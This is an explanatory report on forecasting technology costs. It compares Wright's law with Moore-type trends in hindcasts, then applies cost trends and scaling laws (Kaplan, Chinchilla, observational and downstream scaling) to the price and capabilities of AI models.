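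### When the rules separate

The forecasts differ once output speeds up or slows down. The table shows what a solar panel that costs $1.00 today would cost in ten years, using the estimates from Lafond and colleagues.

| Growth of cumulative output | Moore-type trend | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Twice as fast | $0.30 | $0.09 |
| Half as fast | $0.30 | $0.55 |
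| Stops | $0.30 | $1.00 |

Solar power's growth will have to slow eventually. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at their current rates. Their Moore-type forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios of slower growth. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast and regard the choice between the two rules as an open question.

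The choice of model matters more for governments. A government can make a technology cheaper by subsidizing early purchases if production itself lowers costs, but if costs fall with time alone, the early buyers just pay more. A good fit to Wright's law doesn't show which is true, partly because people also buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

A simple model by the economist William Nordhaus shows how misleading this can be. Suppose experience has no effect on cost, which falls by 5% a year because of general scientific progress. Demand grows by 5% a year on its own, and every 1% fall in price adds another 1%. Output then grows by about 10% a year while cost falls by 5%. An analyst who fits Wright's law finds a b of −0.5 and a learning rate of 29%, although the true learning rate is zero. Adding a time trend to the equation seldom helps, because cumulative output usually tracks time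 too closely for the analyst to separate their effects.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses a better test, US military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed, largely regardless of price, and output rose steeply before falling again. Ford's production of one armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labor needed per car kept falling. This supports Wright's emphasis on cumulative rather than current production.

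They combined three sets of data. The time trend accounted for 33% of the fall in labor per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, 60% of the fall in the cost of 523 military products, and 54% of the fall in contract prices. They concluded that experience and time were about equally important. If that were also true of solar panels, the cost in the "half as fast" row would be about 40 cents, between the two forecasts.

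The even split is a rough average. Some products were much more sensitive to experience than others, and in the contract data the effect of experience disappeared when each category had its own time trend. The results also depend on estimates of how much factories had produced before the war. Most wartime factories made large numbers of a fixed design, whereas many modern products are redesigned every few years.

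Space launch is a recent example of an abrupt change in growth. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) reports that the payload sent to orbit grew by an average of 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and by 31% a year after 2020. Wright's law explains 79% of the variation in the paper's cost data since 1960, and a Moore-type trend explains 74%. But the learning rate rose from about 17% during the Cold War to about 44% afterwards, so a forecaster who relied on the earlier rate would have expected much smaller price cuts.

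### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. For each possible starting year, they estimated μ and K from the previous five yearly changes in cost, then forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They used only five changes for each forecast because many records were just 10 to 20 years long.

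A 30% error would be very unusual for milk but normal for transistors, so they divided each error by the technology's own K. This let them combine the errors for all 53 technologies and compare them with a formula for how errors should grow.

The formula adds two sources of error. One is the future shocks. Each year adds a new shock with variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so after t years they contribute tK². The other is the error in the estimated drift. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies this average by t, which multiplies its variance by t². The total is

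error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

The two parts are equal when t = m. If a forecast covers a longer period than the past data it is based on, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the past trend well enough.

For a five-year forecast, t + t²/m is 5 + 25/3, or 13.3, with three yearly changes and 5 + 25/20, or 6.25, with twenty. The width of a range is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the range from the short record is 1.46 times as wide on a log scale.

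| Years ahead | Typical error from 3 yearly changes | From 20 yearly changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 K | 1.02 K | 1.13 |
| 5 | 3.65 K | 2.50 K | 1.46 |
| 10 | 6.58 K | 3.87 K | 1.70 |
| 20 | 12.4 K | 6.32 K | 1.96 |

These ratios assume that the forecaster knows K. In practice the forecaster also has to estimate K from the data, and three changes give a very poor estimate. The correct ranges then come from Student's t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution when data are scarce. For the same estimate of K, an 80% range for the five-year forecast should be about twice as wide with three changes as with twenty, and a 95% range about three times as wide. If the estimate of K is 0.15, the 80% range with twenty changes runs from the median divided by 1.6 to the median multiplied by 1.6. With three changes, the factor is 2.8.

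The measured errors grew with the forecast horizon almost exactly as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, in which an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by a similar one, so shocks cancel out less often. When they allowed for this, the size and distribution of the errors matched the model well. However, they chose the strength of the autocorrelation (0.63) to fit the errors, and it was much higher than the average of about 0.25 they found in the individual cost records. The correction may therefore also compensate for other problems, such as trends that changed.

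Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the most that could be tested properly. This suggests the trends were stable enough for old data to remain useful. If rates of improvement had changed often, forecasts based on only the most recent years would have done better.

Technologies that improved faster were harder to predict. As a rough rule, K was 0.02 plus about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. With five yearly changes and the correction for autocorrelation, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.5 for PVC plastic, which improved by 7% a year, and by a factor of more than five for transistors, whose log cost fell by 0.50 a year.

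Farmer and Lafond used all 33 yearly changes in their record to forecast solar prices. With their correction, the 80% range for 2023 was about $0.12 to $0.77 per watt, and the actual price was well inside it. They also gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, despite three decades of falling prices.

### Wright against Moore

Lafond and colleagues repeated the hindcasts with Wright's law on 51 of the 53 technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. The Wright's law forecasts had a large advantage because they used each product's actual future production, while the Moore-type forecasts used only past costs.

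Wright's law was still only slightly better. Most of its advantage came at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one rule predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount, so averaging them would remove little of the error. Neither rule was consistently more accurate across individual technologies. Wright's law explained more of the yearly variation in solar and transistor costs, while the Moore-type trend did better for hard disks and wind turbines.

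This near-tie follows from Sahal's result. Lafond and colleagues also worked out when Wright's law should do better, assuming that it is true. The estimate of b is more precise if the growth of cumulative output varied a lot in the past, because the data then show how cost responds to both fast and slow growth. Output of most products in the database had grown too smoothly for this to help. Errors in b matter more if output is about to grow faster than before, because doubling the growth rate quadruples the part of the error variance that comes from b.

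Nagy and colleagues had already compared six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, and the Moore-type trend was nearly as accurate. A formula that used both time and cumulative output fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were large and erratic, so the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Time and cumulative output rise together, so small changes in the data can shift the estimated effect from one to the other. A formula based on annual production did worse than the others over short horizons. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas, so accuracy depended far more on the technology being forecast than on the formula used.

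By contrast, an earlier test by Stephan Alberth in 2008 found that experience curves were much better than time trends for forecasting. Lafond and colleagues note that he measured the forecast horizon in doublings of cumulative output, whereas they used years.

### Limits of the evidence

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear power. Nuclear costs rose about 13% a year in their data. They judged improvement over each technology's full record, including years later than the dates they forecast from. A real forecaster wouldn't have had those later years and might have chosen some of the 13. Most of the data also came from published experience curves, and researchers are more likely to publish a curve for a product that got cheaper. Even with this favorable selection, progress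 was slightly slower than forecast over the longest horizons, although the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

Materials and labor can set a floor under costs. Suppose a machine costs $100, of which $60 is for parts that get 10% cheaper each year and $40 is for materials whose price never changes. The total falls by 6% in the first year and reaches $47 after 20 years. Extrapolating the first year's rate would give $29, less than the cost of the materials alone. Coal power has such a floor because fuel makes up about 40% of its cost, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years.

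Forecasters can reduce this problem by projecting each component separately. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines had become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm had not fallen. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar, the cost of panels and the other costs of installation have both fallen by about 12% a year, so they do not yet see a floor for the cost of solar power.

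A falling unit cost can also hide a change in the product. A modern television is much better than one from the 1950s, and a transistor in a modern chip differs greatly from an early one sold separately. Average cost may fall because buyers switch to a new design, even if no existing design gets cheaper. In space launch, costs within a family of rockets fell by only about 6% per doubling of that family's payload. Terzi and Nicoli found that, since 1995, the move to cheaper rockets has lowered average costs more than improvements to existing rockets have.

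Forecasters using Wright's law must also decide what counts as the same product. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, examined this decision for electrolyzers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. The two main types use different materials and manufacturing processes. Suppose the world has 9 gigawatts of one type and 1 gigawatt of the other, then builds 30 more of the first. Total capacity has doubled twice. With a shared learning rate of 20%, the second type becomes 36% cheaper, but if experience with one type doesn't lower the cost of the other, the second type's cost doesn't change. Forecasters face similar choices about whether Chinese and Western factories learn from each other, and whether builders in one country benefit from projects in another. Atouife and Jenkins find that several defensible choices lead to widely different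 costs, and they recommend forecasting with more than one of them.

A forecaster who uses Wright's law must also predict future production, which the hindcasts by Lafond and colleagues treated as known. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most energy models had underestimated how much renewable energy would be built and overestimated its cost. Terzi and Nicoli had to project the growth in payload when they used data up to 2015 to forecast launch costs to 2025. They tried several ways of doing so, and the results suggested that their method tends to underestimate price falls. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting S-curves, which many forecasters assume the use of a technology will follow. These biases can add to the error in a cost forecast.

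## What cost trends say about AI

The price of AI can mean several things. The price of computation is what a buyer pays for a given amount of arithmetic on AI chips. The price of a fixed capability is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given benchmark score. The cost of the frontier is what it costs to build or run the best model available at a given time. Computation and fixed capabilities have become cheaper, while frontier models have become more expensive.

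### Why AI gets cheaper and more expensive

Suppose one year's best model answers half the questions on a science test for $1. A year later, a small model gets the same score for 20 cents, a fifth of the earlier price. The new best model answers 70% of the questions, but it needs 25 times as much computation as the small one and costs $5, five times as much as the previous best model.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). Prices per token (a word or part of a word) generally fell, but costs rose because newer models are larger and reasoning models generate long passages of working before they answer. In an extreme case, OpenAI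 spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the ARC-AGI reasoning test. Leading AI supercomputers have become more expensive too, with the cost of acquiring one doubling every 13 months, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar rises 49% a year, which makes the same amount of computation about a third cheaper each year. The price of a given AI capability falls much faster because developers also learn to do the same work with less computation. They design more efficient models and train small models to imitate large ones (distillation).

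Part of the fall in the price of a capability comes from shifting costs from running models to training them. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, so that it performs like a larger model but costs less to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that one to two orders of magnitude of extra training compute save about one order of magnitude of compute when the model is used.

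Token prices alone fall more slowly. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that they halved every 1.10 years for cheap models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones (1.6-fold). These falls are probably smaller in part because the models in each price tier also got better.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it chose scores that had once been records and found each later model that reached them at a lower price than any earlier one. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices over time. It left out reasoning models because their long answers make the price per token misleading. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold.

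For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the line falls 40-fold a year. It rests on six prices.

| Date | Cheapest model with at least GPT-4's score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

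With so few points, the estimated rate depends on the method. The first and last prices alone give a fall of about 26-fold a year. The largest drop, from $6.00 to $0.50, took one week and depended on a model that scored exactly 33%, the same as GPT-4. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at about 3 percentage points, so a slightly unlucky test run would have excluded that model.

The same data allow a rough hindcast. From GPT-4's release to May 2024, the price fell at a rate of 133-fold a year. Extending that rate to December 2024 gives $0.007, which would have been 17 times too low, since the lowest price then was $0.12. For GPT-4's score on MMLU, the same calculation gives $0.41 for February 2025, more than twice the actual price of $0.18. These errors are 1.2 and 0.4 OOM over less than nine months.

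Epoch AI also found that prices had recently fallen faster. When it used only data from 2024 onward, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest trends are also the newest and may not last.

Gundlach and colleagues got much lower figures. They calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the token price. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

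| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified is so wide that costs may not have fallen at all.

Gundlach and colleagues say their figures differ from Epoch AI's because they counted tokens, studied more models and covered a later period, April 2024 to November 2025. Counting tokens matters mainly because they included reasoning models. Among the models that Epoch AI studied, the cost of a whole test and the price per token followed similar trends, and the largest gap it found was between declines of 200-fold and 400-fold a year. Both teams found that the cost of reaching a high score fell faster than the cost of reaching a low one. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that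 costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

They also estimated how much of the fall came from better algorithms. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. For these models, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware leaves about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation. This remainder also includes any savings from extra training compute. The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, including those that others had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the 1.43-fold expected from cheaper hardware alone.

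### Progress at a constant price

If users pay more for each answer every year, some of the improvement in benchmark scores comes from higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when they held cost constant. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the faster rate and to 66% at the slower rate.

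Holding cost constant made less difference on the other two benchmarks, lowering the yearly gain from 2.6 to 2.2 on AIME and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. On AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run did about as well as a $1.00 model had three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, improved models' mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of each answer.

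The GPQA result is an association and depends on the sample. Among the seven models that set new records, the yearly gain was 1.00 with or without the adjustment for cost, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of time. Still, a forecaster who extends a line through record scores usually also assumes that spending per question will keep rising.

### What would count as experience

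To apply Wright's law to AI, a forecaster has to decide what counts as production. The number of chips sold is the closest match to Wright's airplanes, but one new chip can do the work of many old ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold over 50% more chips in 2023 than in 2022, but roughly four times as much computing power.

Counting computing power avoids that problem, but a better chip both lowers the price of computation and adds more to the production total, so the two are linked even if nobody learns anything from making chips. Tokens served may be a better measure for the engineers who make models cheaper to run, but companies seldom publish full totals, and a token from a small model takes much less computation than one from a large model. Counting models trained would give a student's experiment the same weight as a billion-dollar training run. Companies also learn from their competitors'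 published papers and open-weight models, which makes it hard to decide whose production to count.

Sahal's result implies that any measure that grows steadily will fit a steady price trend. The table shows the learning rate that each measure would imply if computation keeps getting a third cheaper each year. The growth rates for chips and tokens are illustrative.

| Measure of experience | Yearly growth of the cumulative total | Implied learning rate |
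|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2-fold (assumed) | 33% |
| Computing power of chips | 3.3-fold (Epoch AI's estimate) | 21% |
| Tokens served | 10-fold (assumed) | 11% |

All three curves give the same forecast as long as growth continues at these rates. If the number of chips grew only 1.5-fold next year while tokens still grew tenfold, the chip curve would predict a 21% fall in price and the token curve a 33% fall.

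Nobody appears to have fitted an experience curve to any of these measures for AI and tested it with a hindcast. Epoch AI's quarterly data show why a test would be difficult. Buyers spent about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar improved by 23% in 2024 and by 91% in 2025. Cumulative output grew quickly in both years, so an experience curve would not have predicted such a large difference, which the arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell chips explains better.

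Two yearly changes are also too few to give a useful forecast range. Based on only these two changes, Farmer and Lafond's random walk would forecast a 3.6-fold gain in performance per dollar over three years, with an 80% range from a fourfold decline to a 50-fold gain. A longer comparison suggests a steadier trend. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar that its P100 did in 2016, which is again a gain of about 49% a year over nine years.

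### Why scaling needs efficiency to keep doubling

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) assumes that efficiency grows with calendar time, which avoids having to choose an experience variable. It starts from a scaling law in which a model's error, above a floor that no amount of compute can remove, is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. With Lu's example exponent of −0.063, cutting this error by 10% takes 5.3 times as much compute, and each further 10% cut multiplies the compute by 5.3 again. If efficiency stayed the same, energy and hardware needs would grow by the same factor at each step and soon become unaffordable.

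According to Lu's formula, if the resources available each year stay constant, then after ten years the removable error falls by 14% with no gain in efficiency, by 25% if efficiency doubles every two years, and by 31% if it doubles every 16 months.

However, the resources have not stayed constant. Spending on frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and developers can make up for lower efficiency by spending more for as long as investors will pay. The argument is strongest as a claim about what happens when spending growth slows. The right doubling rate is also uncertain. Lu cites a 16-month doubling time for image-recognition algorithms and a 280-fold fall over two years in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance, which is about four doublings a year. Lu warns that the two figures are not comparable. Using the higher rate to forecast training progress would be misleading because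 it includes savings that developers obtained by spending more on training.

### Shortages and surges

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Growth had been faster in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, at about sixfold. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate for two years would have predicted 36-fold growth, while growth at the later rate was about sixfold over two years. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, enter the sales figures.

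Growth in supply depends on the scarcest component. In March 2026 Epoch AI reported that supply in 2025 had been limited by advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, not by the processors themselves. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 while customers were still asking for more.

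Ordinary memory became scarce too. Alderson, a technology blogger, recorded that the price of one type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Prices kept rising in 2026. Memory had been getting cheaper for decades, so a forecast based on a Moore-type trend would have had prices falling.

Experience curves describe the cost of production, but buyers pay a price that also includes the seller's profit. In a shortage, the price can rise while the cost of production falls. For example, Epoch AI's chip data list Nvidia's chips at their selling price but Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025, and part of the gap is Nvidia's profit. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing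 much faster than supply. If that continues, computation could stop getting cheaper for buyers even if chips keep improving.

Estimates of computing supply also depend on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in simple arithmetic operations grew 2.6-fold.

### What cost trends can forecast

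Cost trends are most useful for forecasting when an existing ability will become affordable. If a model can do a task for $100 today and the cost falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the task will cost between $1 and $4 in two years. At Epoch AI's range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, it would cost between about $1.20 and a hundredth of a cent. The exact figure is very uncertain, but most employers would make the same decision at any of these prices. A forecaster can compare the cost with wages to estimate when adoption will become profitable, although adoption may come later.

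Available compute is also reasonable to forecast. If spending on chips grows 50% a year and performance per dollar grows 49%, the computing power sold grows about 2.2-fold a year. Both inputs have changed abruptly since 2023, so the forecast needs a wide range after the first year or two.

Cost trends cannot show which capability will appear next, because there is no price to extrapolate for an ability that no model has. The price series for GPT-4's performance, for example, begins with GPT-4's release, and Epoch AI requires at least four prices before it reports a trend.

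## Scaling laws: from training compute to model error to benchmark scores

Developers use scaling laws to estimate a model's error before they pay to train it. They train a series of small models, fit a formula to the errors and extend it to the size they plan to build. To forecast what the model will be able to do, they must also predict its scores on tasks from its error. Predicting error has worked well when the training method stays the same, but predicting scores has been much less reliable.

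### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its error, which researchers usually call loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error would be 1.39 for a model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance, and zero for a model that always gave it 100%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this error for models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Error fell as a power law in model size, amount of training text and compute, as long as the other two factors weren't limiting performance. When compute was used optimally, error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 over eight orders of magnitude of compute, so ten times as much compute lowered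 error by 11%. The network's shape, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, had little effect on error.

The law also implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers of the next large models mostly increased model size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

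In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They therefore predicted that Gopher's compute would produce a better model if it were used to train a network a quarter of the size on about four times as much text. They built this model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla was about four times as large as the biggest model in their data, so this was a real forecast, although only of which model would be better.

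Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues reduced the learning rate (the size of the training adjustments) on the same schedule in every run, regardless of its length. This made training on less text look less effective than it could be. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the rest to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. These make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with small models and counted parameters the same way, they got close to Kaplan's answer.

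### Predicted error for two budgets

Hoffmann and colleagues described error with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no model can predict every word that people write. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to learn from it.

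Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated that E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table uses these values for Chinchilla's budget and for a budget 100 times larger.

| | Chinchilla's budget | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Operations (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
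| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^α | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| B/D^β | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Predicted error (L) | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

Using a hundred times as much compute lowers the error by 4%, although it removes 56% of the error above the floor. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. Because these differences are small, a forecast has to be very precise to be useful. Near the larger budget, a mistake of 0.01 in the predicted error is equivalent to changing the compute by a factor of more than two.

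The same formula gives an error of 2.000 for Gopher. A model with a better balance of size and training text could have reached that error with about half of Gopher's compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart, found that the published formula didn't fit them, and re-estimated it. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The published formula implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula gives about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. With the original values, the step from the first budget to the second would lower error by 0.115 instead of 0.088, almost a third more. The published uncertainty ranges were also far too narrow. Justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

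The choice of formula matters even more. Kaplan's law has no floor, so 100 times as much compute lowers error by 21%, compared with 4% in the table. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different training text, but much of the gap comes from the floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend would have to flatten eventually, though their data showed no sign of it. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that differences in formula, training and curve fitting could lead to significantly different conclusions. Many of the papers left out details that other researchers would need to check the results.

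### From error to a score

A small, smooth fall in error can produce a large change in a test score. Suppose a mathematics problem takes ten steps and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, its chance of solving the problem rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. Someone who looked only at the final answers would see almost no progress and then a sharp rise.

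Forecasters usually model benchmark scores as an S-shaped function of model error or training compute, similar to the curve that scores follow over time. In the most common version, the log odds of a correct answer rise linearly as error falls or as the logarithm of compute grows.

A smooth curve can look like a jump when too few models are tested. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that many reports of abilities that suddenly "emerge" used only about five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute. If the curve is steep, all five may fall before or after the rise.

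Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one, a problem that *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* examines. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 28%, 22% and 20%, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 40% but one of the wrong answers 45%, so it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probability of each wrong answer will change as models grow.

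The link also depends on the training text. Models trained on the same data to the same error tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on this pattern, which earlier researchers had found. The pattern may not hold when the data change, and developers change their data with almost every new model.

### Finding a common ability factor

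Few forecasters can afford to train their own series of models, so some use public ones. But some developers produce much more capable models than others with the same amount of compute. David Owen fitted S-curves relating benchmark scores to compute for public models from different developers despite these differences. Ruan and colleagues later developed "observational" scaling laws to account for them.

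They collected the scores of 77 models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes built in much the same way. They looked for a few underlying factors that could account for the differences in scores. A model that is good at one test is usually good at the others, so one factor, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Three factors accounted for about 97%.

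Within each family, this general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

S is the ability and C is the compute, while θ and ν differ between families. Finally, they fitted one S-curve for all the families, from the ability factors to the score on a harder task. The method puts every model on a common scale, the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to perform equally well. Effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gain from better algorithms, is a similar idea.

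To test the method, they fitted curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. Other researchers had reported sudden jumps in performance on the four test tasks, which included unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves to even smaller models. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those based on compute alone. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and found that September that the formulas predicted the scores of 20 newer models well, including Llama 3.1 405B.

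For agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions, they predicted GPT-4's performance from much weaker models. But the test set contained only one or two models per benchmark, and the prediction used GPT-4's own scores on easier tests, so it could only be made after GPT-4 had been trained. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster must first predict its general ability, either from the planned compute and a guess about the new model family's efficiency, or from a trend over time.

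### Tests of predictions from compute and error

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores improve smoothly enough as model error fell to fit a simple formula. On the others, scores were noisy, had no trend, rose and then fell, got worse as the models improved, or jumped. Small choices could also reverse a result. For example, measuring error on code instead of web text changed which training dataset looked better for a question-answering test called CoQA.

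They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed clearly different patterns. On one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's data seemed to have no trend only because its models were too similar in quality. Some of the tasks outside the 39% may therefore still be predictable. They might follow an S-curve that the formula did not allow for, or show a trend across a wider range of models.

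Apple researchers soon reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the error step and predicted scores directly from compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and A and α differ by benchmark. If α is 0.3, a model that scores 20% would score 4% with a tenth of its original compute, 45% with ten times as much, and 67% with 100 times as much.

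They fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They argue that the usual method, which predicts error from compute and then score from error, does worse because mistakes in the first step carry over into the second.

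Three features made this test easier than forecasting the next frontier model. All the models used the same design and data mixture. The researchers left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, so the method can't show when an ability will first appear. And a 6.7-fold increase in compute is only about 14 months of progress at the frontier's fivefold yearly growth.

OpenAI made a longer extrapolation in 2023. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company predicted GPT-4's success on programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. Average performance across problems was predictable, but performance on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew.

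Researchers can also use a neural network to find the pattern instead of choosing a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one that learned from the training records of public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves. The network uses a model's accuracy so far, so it is better suited to predicting the final accuracy of a training run already under way than that of a model whose training hasn't started.

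Training methods also change, and none of these tests of larger models examined that directly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of public models to fit a curve for the score that the best models reach with a given amount of compute, set so that about 98% of models should score below it. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months.

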